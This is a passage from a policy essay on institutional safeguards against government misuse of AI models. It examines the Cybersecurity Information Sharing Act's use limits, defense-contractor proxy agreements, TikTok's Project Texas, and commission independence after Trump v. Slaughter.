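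Trump withdrew the troops from Los Angeles after the Chicago ruling. The government then gave up its appeals in a parallel case about Oregon, and the Ninth Circuit (2026) dismissed them in February. The government also wanted to drop the California appeal over the call-up, but a panel decided it anyway. On October 23, 2026, the panel ruled two to one that the call-up had probably been illegal (Somin, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*). It held that courts can review such decisions and owe the president only limited deference. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, thought the court should not have ruled once the government wanted to withdraw the appeal (*Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump's National Guard Deployment to LA Was Unlawful*, 2026).

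Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the president can still invoke the Insurrection Act or claim inherent constitutional power, though the Supreme Court's reasoning makes both harder. The courts eventually set limits, but the October ruling came more than sixteen months after the call-up and long after the troops had left. An agency could go through several generations of AI models in that time.

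### Soldiers in the street and prompts in a data center

California won its trial partly because people could see the troops. The vice mayor of Carpinteria photographed them at a roadblock and filmed them turning away a woman with a megaphone. Bystanders could not record an official prompting an AI system inside a secure facility.

Even when soldiers work in public, they can be hard to identify, and possible violations can go unnoticed. Neither the general in command nor the local immigration director could always tell soldiers from federal agents in photographs of the raids. The National Immigration Law Center's *U.S. Military Likely Violated Posse Comitatus Act During 2025 Immigration Raids* (October 2026) described a newly obtained military document that seems to reveal another violation from that summer, which had gone unnoticed for more than a year. The center is an advocacy group, and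 no court has ruled on its reading of the document. The troops were trained to report violations, but none of them is known to have done so, perhaps because their superiors had told them that the work was legal.

Supporters of an AI firewall can reply that logs would make up for the missing witnesses. A tamper-evident log of every prompt would be more complete than a few photographs, and it would not depend on someone being there to see what happened. In the Los Angeles case, Breyer also relied heavily on written records, including the military's own slides, debriefs and emails. But California obtained those records because it had already sued over troops that everyone knew were there. Nobody would know to ask for the logs of a secret facility, so the facility would have to send them to an outside reader automatically. That reader would need the full text of each prompt, because an entry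 marked "security test" reveals no more than a request for "protection" did. And if the agency ran a copy of the model on other machines, the logs would not show it.

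## Use limits in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress invited companies to give agencies sensitive security information and listed the only purposes for which the agencies may use it. A similar list could govern the reports an AI developer sends to the agencies protecting it. It would do much less to limit how the agencies run the developer's model, because the same prompt can serve as a test or an attack.

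### The bargain

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators," which are technical clues to an attack, such as the address of a server that hackers use or a description of the flaw they exploited. Companies may share these indicators, and the defenses they have tried, with the government and with each other. In return, under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. Competitors may exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. Companies keep trade-secret protection for the information they share, and agencies must not release it in response to public-records requests.

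Sharing is voluntary, and nothing in the Act lets an agency demand indicators or withhold contracts or its own warnings from organizations that don't share them. An AI developer that has just found intruders in its network would probably want similar terms, since a full account of the break-in could help customers or investors sue it.

### Section 1504(d)(5), clause by clause

Under section 1504(d)(5) of title 6, agencies may disclose, keep and use the shared information "solely" for the purposes in subparagraph (A).

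| Clause | Rule for agencies |
|---|---|
| (A)(i) | May use the information for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting computer systems and the data on them |
| (A)(ii) | May use it to identify a threat, the source of a threat, or a security vulnerability |
| (A)(iii) | May use it against a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction |
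| (A)(iv) | May use it against a serious threat to a minor, including by prosecuting someone |
| (A)(v) | May use it to prevent, investigate, disrupt or prosecute crimes that arise from a threat in (iii), as well as fraud, identity theft, hacking, espionage and theft of trade secrets |
| (B) | May not disclose, keep or use it for anything else |
| (C) | Must follow the privacy guidelines and protect personal information |
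| (D) | May not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, though it may inform cybersecurity rules |

Clause (iii) requires a "specific" threat, so a general worry about the economy would not be enough. Clause (v) is looser because it covers past crimes and, for offenses such as fraud and trade-secret theft, requires no threat to life or to the economy. If a developer reported that someone had copied its weights, prosecutors could use the report against a foreign spy, as the developer would probably want, but also against an employee whose case the developer would rather handle privately.

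The ban on regulatory use in (D) is meant for companies that fear a regulator will use their reports to the government as evidence against them. AI developers have a particular reason to want this ban, because the NSA both helps protect them and judges their models.

The Act's use limits have gaps, however. A company may give the same information to the FBI by another lawful route, and the Act does not restrict what the FBI does with that copy. The Act also leaves "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities" unaffected. It is unclear how this provision fits with a closed list of purposes when the NSA holds the information.

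### Personal information and the civilian entrance

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so, according to the U.S. Code. The government must promptly destroy personal information once it knows the information has no connection to a permitted use. It must also limit how long it keeps indicators and tell recipients when something it shared was not an indicator. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice review these rules at least every two years, according to their *Privacy and Civil Liberties Final Guidelines* (2023).

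Congress also chose a civilian agency, the Department of Homeland Security, to receive the information. The department runs the main system through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The president may let another agency set up a second system after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but may not choose the Pentagon or the NSA.

This keeps the NSA from collecting the information directly through such a system, but the NSA can still receive it. Homeland Security must pass indicators on in real time to the other departments named in the Act, including the Pentagon, and may delay them only under controls that all those departments have agreed to. Having AI developers share information through a civilian agency would offer equally little protection if that agency had to forward everything it received.

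### What the reviews found

Every two years, the inspectors general of six departments and of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must report jointly on whether agencies used the information properly. They must describe any significant violations and say how many prosecutions used the information. Homeland Security's inspector general also reviews the sharing system. The figures below come from that office's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

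| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 18 | 87 |

The totals vary so much because a few participants supply most of the data. In 2022 a federal partner that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the collection for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the 2024 total probably counts many of them twice.

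The number of participants fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024, which DHS OIG links to weak outreach by CISA. The intelligence community inspector general's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2019) found that some companies were also unsure whether the liability protection covered anything shared outside the department's system. Legal protection and limits on use were evidently not enough to keep companies in the program.

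The joint reports of 2017, 2019 and 2025 recorded no cases of improperly shared personal information. *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded that all seven agencies had met the Act's requirements for sharing threat information and removing personal details, although it relied partly on the inspectors general.

Much of this evidence is officials' own statements. For IC OIG's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2017), the inspectors general sent agencies questions and compiled the answers. Auditors later tested samples too, but some were very small. Homeland Security's inspector general checked whether the department had classified and shared indicators properly in 2024 by looking at 17 unclassified ones out of about ten million.

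The reports also don't show how many prosecutions used the shared information, which would be the most informative figure about misuse. In 2017 and 2019 the Justice Department told auditors that it could not measure this because evidence in a case may come from several sources. According to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), officials later said the department was not tracking the figure, although the Act requires the inspectors general to report it. Senior prosecutors who review hacking cases generally could not recall one in which such information had served as evidence. That is somewhat reassuring, but shared information can start an investigation without being used as evidence in court.

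Military agencies were slow to comply. In November 2018 DoD OIG's *DoD Actions to Implement the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Requirements* found that none of the four Pentagon organizations it reviewed had carried out all the requirements. One of them, the Cyber Crime Center, had not confirmed the security clearances of 5 of 32 people sampled, and then removed 429 users from its system. The Pentagon deleted the findings on the NSA from the public version, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon still has not implemented a 2015 law requiring cyberthreat sharing*. By 2025 auditors considered the policies of all Pentagon components sufficient.

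In 2017, the inspectors general disagreed about whether the Act covered all sharing of threat information or only sharing through Homeland Security. The NSA reported only on the Homeland Security channels, while the other agencies reported on everything they shared. The NSA had not yet loaded data from the Homeland Security system into its own databases, because it was still working out how to tag the data so that only the right analysts would see it. It still had not done so at the end of 2018, more than two years after the system started. Labeling information by permitted use is possible, but it was slow even for an agency with the NSA's technical skill.

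### The dispute over criminal investigations

While Congress was debating the Act, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, called it "a surveillance bill by another name." Privacy groups feared that companies would share information for defense and that the police would then search it for evidence of unrelated crimes. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) repeated the objection after the government published its guidance on the Act. It pointed out that the permitted uses went beyond cybersecurity and emergencies to include preventing serious economic harm and investigating crimes such as identity theft, trade-secret theft and offenses under the Espionage Act.

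The bill's sponsors, Republican Richard Burr and Democrat Dianne Feinstein, replied that sharing was voluntary and that companies had to remove irrelevant personal information first. They also dropped "serious violent felonies" from the permitted uses before the Senate voted. The exceptions for threats to life are easy to defend, since an official who learns of a planned murder should not have to ignore it. The exception for the crimes listed in clause (v) is harder to defend, because those crimes need not involve an emergency. Without a count of investigations and prosecutions, neither side can show how often agencies have relied on that clause.

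### Expiry and short-term renewals

The Act expired on September 30, 2025, at the end of its planned ten years and just before a government shutdown. The funding bill that ended the shutdown in November revived it until January 30, 2026. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that it has lapsed once more since then. The latest stopgap funding bill extended the Act to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The Act was therefore in force in early December 2026, but would expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

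A long renewal has support in both parties. A House committee voted unanimously for a bill to extend the Act through 2035, and Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills with the same end date. But Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked them (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, Roll Call, 2026). He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters says Paul is confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. In November, business groups were trying to get a ten-year renewal into the annual defense bill (*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks, 2026).

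Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He said the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining in. He also wants Congress to update the Act's definitions to cover AI threats such as distillation attacks.

After the Act expires, its limits still apply to information that agencies obtained under it earlier. They do not appear to cover what companies share during a lapse, because the closed list applies only to information provided under the Act. In September 2025, CISA said it could keep running the sharing system even if the Act expired, CyberScoop reported. Companies could therefore keep sending information after the statutory limits on its use had lapsed. If an AI charter expires, the agency should lose its access, but the ban on use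 should remain.

### Why purpose limits work better for data than for models

Much of the Act would suit the attack reports that developers and agencies exchange. An agency can label a report with its permitted uses, record who opens it and delete it after a fixed time. The ban on regulatory use would make developers less afraid to admit a break-in. A stronger version of the rule on contracts could stop an agency from demanding access to a model as a condition of doing business.

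A model is much harder to control with use limits like the Act's. An official who blocks a hacker's server address and a detective who traces its owner use the same indicator differently, and the detective's work usually leaves a case file. But a single run of a model can serve both protection and another government use. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model could break into a widely used router, so an official asks the model to find a flaw in the router's software and write code that exploits it. If the model succeeds, the official has completed a security test and also has a working cyberweapon. The prompt, the output and the log would look the same if the official had wanted the weapon from the start.

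Copying the Act's list of permitted uses into an AI charter would leave a large loophole. Clause (ii) lets agencies use shared information to identify a security vulnerability. If the same words applied to model weights, an agency could use the model to search any software for flaws.

A better rule would restrict what testers may have the model attack and what they may keep. Testers could use software written for the test, with planted flaws, so the attack code would be of little use elsewhere. But a model's results on artificial software may not show how well it can attack real systems. For tests on real software, an independent custodian could run the model, report every flaw to the manufacturer and give the agency only a score.

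The agency's experts might reasonably object that they cannot determine from a score whether the model found a new kind of attack or repeated a known one. But anyone who reads the output can remember it. The Justice Department says it cannot separate what it learned under the Act from what it learned elsewhere. An auditor would find it at least as hard to establish whether an analyst's idea for an attack came from the model.

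## Trusted custodians: proxy boards and TikTok's Project Texas

An independent custodian could hold a share of a model's key, run sensitive tests or read an agency's logs, but only if the agency doesn't control the custodian. The United States has used custodians for decades in companies whose owners it distrusts. It puts vetted Americans in charge of foreign-owned defense contractors, and it spent years negotiating a similar plan for TikTok before rejecting it. Both arrangements relied on the government to approve the custodians, which is a serious flaw if the custodians have to guard against the government.

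### Five ways to keep a foreign owner out

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot receive a clearance for classified work until it has dealt with the risk that its owner will see secrets or interfere. Title 32, Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations provides five main instruments for addressing foreign ownership.

| Instrument | When it may be enough | What happens to the owner's power |
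|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to choose a director | The board certifies each year that the owner is shut out of classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner may choose a director but does not control the company | The owner keeps its seat, and at least one cleared outside director joins the board |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | The owner keeps a minority of seats, and the most secret work may need a finding that access is in the national interest |
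| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | Cleared US citizens take legal title to the shares and vote them |

The last three differ in how much control they leave the owner. The owner still has some say in how the business is run under a special security agreement. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, it gives up nearly all control, and in return the company can compete for any classified contract.

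### Inside a proxy agreement

Leonardo DRS's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the full text of a proxy agreement. Leonardo DRS makes radars, sensors and electronic warfare systems for the Pentagon. The Italian company Leonardo owns about 72 percent of it through subsidiaries, and the Italian government owns about 30 percent of Leonardo. Since March 1, 2025, when the current agreement took effect, at least five proxy holders have voted Leonardo's shares in Leonardo DRS as if the shares were their own.

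Leonardo's American holding company picks the proxy holders, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security, must approve them before they can start. Proxy holders must be US citizens who live in the country, qualify for a security clearance and have no earlier ties to the company or its owner. The five who signed included George Casey, a former Army chief of staff, and Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser. Their government careers make them credible guards against a foreign owner, but would be a drawback if their job were to refuse the Pentagon.

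Leonardo keeps its share of the profits and a veto over a few large decisions. The proxy holders need its written approval to merge or dissolve the company, file for bankruptcy, borrow beyond a set limit, or buy or sell businesses worth more than 2 percent of the previous year's revenue. Leonardo may dismiss a proxy holder for gross negligence or willful misconduct after giving DCSA 20 days' notice. It needs DCSA's permission to dismiss one it thinks has broken the agreement in some other way, such as by failing to protect Leonardo's legitimate economic interests. The company pays the proxy holders an amount Leonardo approves. Nobody may cut that pay while they are in office, a rule that also protects the independence of federal judges.

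Every meeting between the company and its foreign affiliates, wherever it takes place, needs a written request and a proxy holder's advance approval. The company records the date, place, participants and substance of each meeting. Employees who meet socially must report it afterwards. A visit of more than 30 consecutive business days also needs DCSA's approval.

The company's security officer handles this day to day. *FOCI* (Koleff, 2025) describes the routine at Sparton DeLeon Springs, another contractor under a proxy agreement. Staff must request visits and calls seven days ahead and write a report after each visit. The company reviews emails with the foreign parent and may not share a network with it. Employees are to reply "I can't answer that question" if the parent asks about protected technology.

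A contractor can avoid some of these limits if its foreign parent owns it through an American company with its own special security agreement, because that company does not count as a foreign affiliate. Koleff calls the company a "buffer" with which the contractor can collaborate openly on unclassified matters, except in restricted categories like networks, staff evaluations and technically sensitive data. But the foreign parent may have directors on the buffer's board. An AI agency could similarly use a friendly contractor as a buffer, so a ban on contact with the agency would have to cover its contractors.

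DCSA meets the company's security committee at least once a year and receives an annual report on any violations. It may read the visit logs and the proxy holders' minutes. The Pentagon makes the final decision on how to interpret the agreement and can add any safeguard it thinks necessary. After a serious breach, it can move the company's classified contracts to a competitor at the company's expense.

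### What auditors found

The most detailed audit, GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), examined 14 foreign-owned or partly foreign-owned contractors at a time when 54 companies operated under voting trusts, proxy agreements or special security agreements. At only two of the 14 did the custodians seem actively involved in both management and security. Most attended four meetings a year and left the rest to the security officer, an employee of the company they were supposed to watch. When officials suggested that custodians at two companies monitor more closely, some flatly refused, saying they had held important positions and that such detailed work was not their role.

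Some proxy holders had conflicts of interest. One had hidden an earlier role in a joint venture with the foreign owner, and stayed on after the government found out. He also earned about $272,000 a year as the company's part-time chief executive, compared with $50,000 as a proxy holder. The company's proxy holders refused to let government investigators interview employees unsupervised, citing their duty to the firm.

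The owners found other ways to influence the proxy companies. One owner rejected a company's strategic plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included more collaboration. Another proxy company owed its owner more than the company was worth. One company logged 1,912 phone calls with its owner's representatives in a year, but most agreements did not require companies to log calls. The government began asking for phone records during the audit. By 2020, however, a DCSA page listed a memo titled "Removal of Phone Log Requirement."

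GAO did not investigate whether any foreign owner had obtained secrets, so its evidence shows weak supervision but not leaks. The Pentagon disputed that most custodians did little, though it agreed that some should do more.

Nine years later, GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) found that DCSA's predecessor did not know how many contractors were operating under protective measures. The agency relied on companies to report their own foreign deals, and some did so months late. One foreign-owned contractor appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any protective measure was in place. The Pentagon rejected GAO's recommendations and said its process was adequate.

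GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and recorded 815 violations, with 479 staff and $163 million. These figures cover all cleared contractors, not only foreign-owned ones. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 facilities, and Pentagon guidance generally calls for reviewing each one every 12 or 18 months. Even at 18 months, that would take about 8,300 reviews a year.

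A rule that the Pentagon proposed in May 2026 would extend FOCI checks to many unclassified contracts and raise DCSA's yearly caseload from roughly 2,000 to an estimated 41,000, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Inside Government Contracts' *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reported in July that Congress was considering further extensions in the annual defense bill. If a government with strong reasons to watch these custodians has struggled to do so, an AI custodian should not depend on occasional inspections to stay alert.

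### Project Texas step by step

TikTok had no classified contracts, but US officials feared that China could make its Chinese parent, ByteDance, hand over data on the app's roughly 170 million American users or change what the app showed them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, negotiated with the company for years, and ByteDance submitted its final proposal in August 2022. TikTok called the plan Project Texas, after the home state of Oracle, its American technology partner, and began to carry it out without waiting for approval.

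1. TikTok set up a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to control access to American users' data and handle other sensitive work.
2. The subsidiary would have its own board, and the government would have to approve its security directors.
3. Oracle would host the American platform and its protected data in its cloud, and watch the traffic in and out.
4. Oracle would inspect the source code and build the app from the code it had checked, so that ByteDance could not slip in a different version.
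5. Outside auditors and monitors would check compliance.
6. If the company broke specified terms, the government could suspend TikTok in the United States.

TikTok told the courts that it had spent more than $2 billion on Project Texas. In January 2023, Matt Perault and Samm Sacks wrote on the website Lawfare that the project was expected to cost $700 million to $1 billion a year to run.

The plan had better technical controls than an ordinary proxy agreement but left the owner with more power. ByteDance would still own TikTok and develop its recommendation algorithm, the software that picks videos for each user. Oracle would also depend on TikTok for its fees while inspecting TikTok's code.

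### Leaks across the barrier

Much of the evidence of data leaks dates from before the plan was fully in place. In June 2022, BuzzFeed News reported on recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, in which employees said engineers in China had repeatedly accessed American data. In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained data on journalists while looking for the source of leaks to the press. These cases show why TikTok needed a barrier, but not that the completed barrier would have failed.

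A Wall Street Journal report from January 2024 is more damaging, because the separate subsidiary was operating by then. The newspaper found that managers sometimes told the subsidiary's staff to share data with colleagues elsewhere in the company, including at ByteDance, outside official channels. The data included users' email addresses and birth dates. In July 2024, the Justice Department told the appeals court that employees had also sent sensitive data about Americans through Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system, and that some of it had ended up on servers in China.

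The staff who shared data through unofficial channels could do so without breaking any encryption because they worked on one side of the barrier and had managers or colleagues on the other. An AI custodian would have the same weakness if its engineers expected their next job to come from the agency.

### Why the government refused, and what the courts said

In March 2023, CFIUS told ByteDance to sell TikTok. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok sued and argued that Project Texas would protect Americans while restricting speech less than the law would.

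The government gave the courts several reasons for rejecting the plan. Some American data could still go to China under exceptions, and ByteDance's leaders would still have influence over the American business. Officials also said they lacked the means to detect violations. The source code had about two billion lines, which Oracle estimated would take three years to review, and ByteDance kept changing it. A power to suspend the app would be of little use if nobody noticed the violations. The officials argued that the plan would ultimately require them to trust ByteDance.

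On December 6, 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law. The majority in *TikTok v. Garland* applied the most demanding test for restrictions on speech and still accepted the government's judgment that Project Texas was not enough. The judges saw no reason to substitute their own after officials had spent years negotiating with the company.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. It used a less demanding test and relied on the danger to Americans' data. The justices said the law's validity did not depend on whether they thought the government had chosen the best approach. They based the decision on the public record, not on classified evidence that TikTok had not been allowed to see.

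In these cases, the government argued that a barrier is inadequate if outsiders can't check the code and have to trust the party behind it. A developer could make the same argument about an agency that promises not to use a model. But courts that defer to officials on whether a custodian is good enough would probably defer again if officials called an AI custodian too weak to stop foreign spies or too slow in an emergency.

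### The joint venture of 2026

The ban took effect on January 19, 2025, but President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the reprieve several times. In September he declared that a planned sale met the law's requirements. If an AI charter left enforcement to the executive branch, a president could suspend enforcement in the same way.

The deal closed on January 22, 2026. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took charge of American users' data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm. The investment firm Silver Lake, the Emirati investor MGX and Oracle each own 15 percent, and ByteDance owns 19.9 percent, just below the law's limit of 20. Americans hold most of the seven board seats. The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and is to retrain it on American data in Oracle's cloud, while ByteDance keeps advertising and online shopping.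 Critics in Congress questioned whether the license complies with the law, which forbids the two companies from cooperating on running the algorithm.

The new owners were more independent of China, but some users soon worried about how close they were to Washington. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump. Within days of the closing, users complained that the app was suppressing posts critical of the president, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. The company blamed a power failure at a data center. Whatever the cause, the complaints were about influence from Washington, which Project Texas had not been designed to prevent. Its safeguards were meant to keep ByteDance and China out, and the U.S. government enforced them.

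### A custodian that guards against the government

Proxy holders and the directors of Project Texas had to protect the government from an owner it distrusted. An AI custodian would have to protect the owner and the public from the government, and sometimes the public from the owner. If DCSA approved and inspected this custodian, the Pentagon would be supervising the person meant to restrain one of its own agencies, and could withdraw that person's clearance.

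The US government backs a proxy holder who resists a foreign owner, but a custodian that refuses a government agency can rely only on a contract or statute, a court and whatever it physically controls. Its most dependable power is to withhold its share of a split key, so the custodian has to be in place before the agency receives a working copy of the model.

The table changes the proxy agreement as little as possible. The right-hand column is a suggestion and comes from no bill.

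| Question | Proxy agreement | AI custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates? | The foreign owner | Outside technical bodies, which supply a list |
| Who approves? | DCSA | A panel of federal judges, after the developer and the agency have each struck names |
| Who pays? | The company | A fund that the developer fills before the term begins |
| Who can dismiss? | The owner for gross misconduct, otherwise only with DCSA's permission | The judges, for stated reasons and after a hearing |
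| Who settles disputes? | The Pentagon | A court |

Letting both sides strike names would keep out the candidates each fears most. But it could also leave only people too timid to refuse anyone, so someone else should make the final choice. A panel of three judges made similar appointments from 1978 to 1999, choosing independent counsels to investigate senior officials, and the Supreme Court upheld the system in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). The Court has since read that decision narrowly, however, and Congress let the law lapse after both parties came to resent it.

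A private custodian might avoid part of this problem. If it holds a key under a contract with the developer and exercises no government power, it has no public office from which a president could dismiss it. But the developer could then choose a custodian that would never oppose it, and a private company has little protection if the government orders it to cooperate. A statute could require developers to have a private custodian, set the conditions for its independence and forbid agencies to pressure it.

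Paying for the whole term in advance would prevent either side from punishing a refusal by cutting the budget. The rule against lowering proxy holders' pay is also worth copying, as is a clause in Leonardo DRS's agreement that bars the foreign affiliates from recruiting the company's staff without its security committee's approval. For AI, the recruiting ban should apply to the agency and its contractors, and last for some years after an employee leaves the custodian.

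In the 1990s, contractors paid their custodians between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, mostly to attend quarterly meetings. Here the money would have to pay for engineers who read logs every day, because they would need to recognize an improper prompt among thousands. The cost should still be far below that of Project Texas, because the custodian would not have to host a service for 170 million people.

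Officials would object that nobody elected this custodian and that it could block urgent work. Limiting its powers to the protected copy of the model would partly answer these objections, since agencies could still buy ordinary access. The same foreign spies who target the developer would also target the custodian, and if it asked the NSA to secure its systems, the agency could gain access to the custodian's share of the key. But a key share is much easier to protect than a laboratory, because it can be kept on a device in a vault with no network connection and is useless to a thief on its own.

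## Custody by several agencies or a bipartisan commission

Congress could keep the keys to a model's weights inside the government, rather than with a private custodian, and divide control over them. It could split the keys among several federal agencies, which would all have to consent before anyone unlocked the weights, or give them to an independent commission with members from both parties. The agencies all answer to the same president, so requiring each one's consent offers little protection against him. Independent commissions were long the standard American solution to this problem, but since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the president can probably fire their members at will.

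### Consent from several agencies

Suppose the NSA, the Commerce Department and the Energy Department each hold one share of a 3-of-3 key to a protected model. If the NSA wanted to use the model to look for flaws in a foreign network, it would have to persuade officials in both departments. An NSA team couldn't act alone, and all three agencies would have records of the use, each overseen by a different inspector general. The agencies' interests also differ, as the 2026 dispute over who should evaluate new models showed.

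This protection fails if the order comes from the White House, because the president can tell all three agency heads to consent and dismiss any who refuse. Extra key holders add no protection if they all obey the same order, as the earlier arithmetic on threshold keys showed. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening.

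The refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours, but the public outcry helped end his presidency ten months later. Officials who refused to unlock a classified model might have to stay silent about why they left.

### How a commission would hold the keys

A typical US commission has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Congress has several ways to protect them from pressure.

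| Protection | What it is for | How a president could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Party-balance limit, usually three of five seats | Keeps one party from filling every seat | Nominate friendly members of the other party, or leave its seats empty |
| Staggered fixed terms | Keeps one president from replacing everyone at once | Dismiss members before their terms end |
| For-cause protection | Allows dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty | Challenge the protection in court as unconstitutional |
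| Quorum rule | Keeps a few members from acting for the whole commission | Dismiss enough members to paralyze it |
| Own funding | Keeps others from punishing a refusal through the budget | Install a chair who declines to collect the money |

Most of these protections depend on the for-cause rule. If five members serve staggered six-year terms, a seat opens about every 14 months, so a president fills three or four seats in a four-year term. But a president who can dismiss members at will can empty all five seats on his first day. Independent funding also gives little protection if an agency's chief is hostile to the agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

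Party balance alone would not keep a model locked either, because three members from the president's party could outvote the other two. The statute should therefore require four votes to release the key, even when some of the five seats are vacant. Otherwise a president could dismiss the two opposition members and let the remaining three release it by a unanimous vote.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

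Impeachment is the only way of removing officials that the Constitution mentions. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss executive officers without the Senate's consent. It made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and antitrust agency, without giving any of the reasons the law required, and Humphrey's executor sued for back pay. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate because it regarded the FTC's work as "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" rather than executive. Congress relied on that decision for decades when it created independent agencies.

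The Court later narrowed the exception. In 2010 it struck down an arrangement in which only officials with for-cause protection could dismiss other officials who had the same protection. In *Seila Law* (2020) it ruled that Congress could not give that protection to the consumer bureau's sole director, and it limited *Humphrey's* to expert boards without substantial executive power.

Trump then dismissed dozens of protected officials, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). One who sued was Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), the Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while her case continued because it found the government likely to show that the labor board exercised "considerable executive power."

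In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on June 29, the Supreme Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Trump had fired both of the FTC's remaining Democrats in March 2025, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he was entitled to fire them.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person. The president cannot carry out the laws alone, so other officials act for him, and Roberts argued that voters can hold him responsible for those officials' actions only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also relied on the first Congress, which in his reading accepted in 1789 that the power to dismiss officials belonged to the president. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and the majority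 considered all of these powers executive.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the framers held a wider range of views, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She predicted "chaos" as lower courts tried to work out which other officials the ruling covered.

A footnote in Roberts's opinion is important for a commission that holds keys, because when the Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out only that provision and leaves the rest of the law in force. An AI commission would then still hold the keys but lose its independence, since the president could remove its members at will. Congress could guard against this with a clause that ends the commission's power to release the keys if a court strikes down its members' protection from removal.

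### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump in *Trump v. Cook*, which concerned his attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. He had claimed to have cause, but his administration had not given her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the protection that the Court upheld as narrow and based on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. Cleary Gottlieb, another law firm, suggests in *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) that the Fed's exception may be unique.

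The tradition goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced the money supply in the country's early decades without full presidential control. An AI commission has no comparable early precedent. The closest is probably the Atomic Energy Commission, which was created only in 1946.

### What Congress can still do

The majority left room for bodies that exercise no executive power. Congress may create an independent agency to help it with its own work, such as investigating and reporting. A commission that only read an agency's logs and reported violations to Congress would have a good chance of keeping its independence.

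A power to withhold the key is more doubtful. The commission's lawyers could argue that it doesn't regulate anyone, because it writes no rules for private companies, takes none of them to court, and only declines to unlock something that belongs to a developer. The government would answer that deciding whether the NSA may use a weapon or an intelligence tool is a core executive decision. The government would probably win if Congress had created the commission and given it a veto over the Pentagon.

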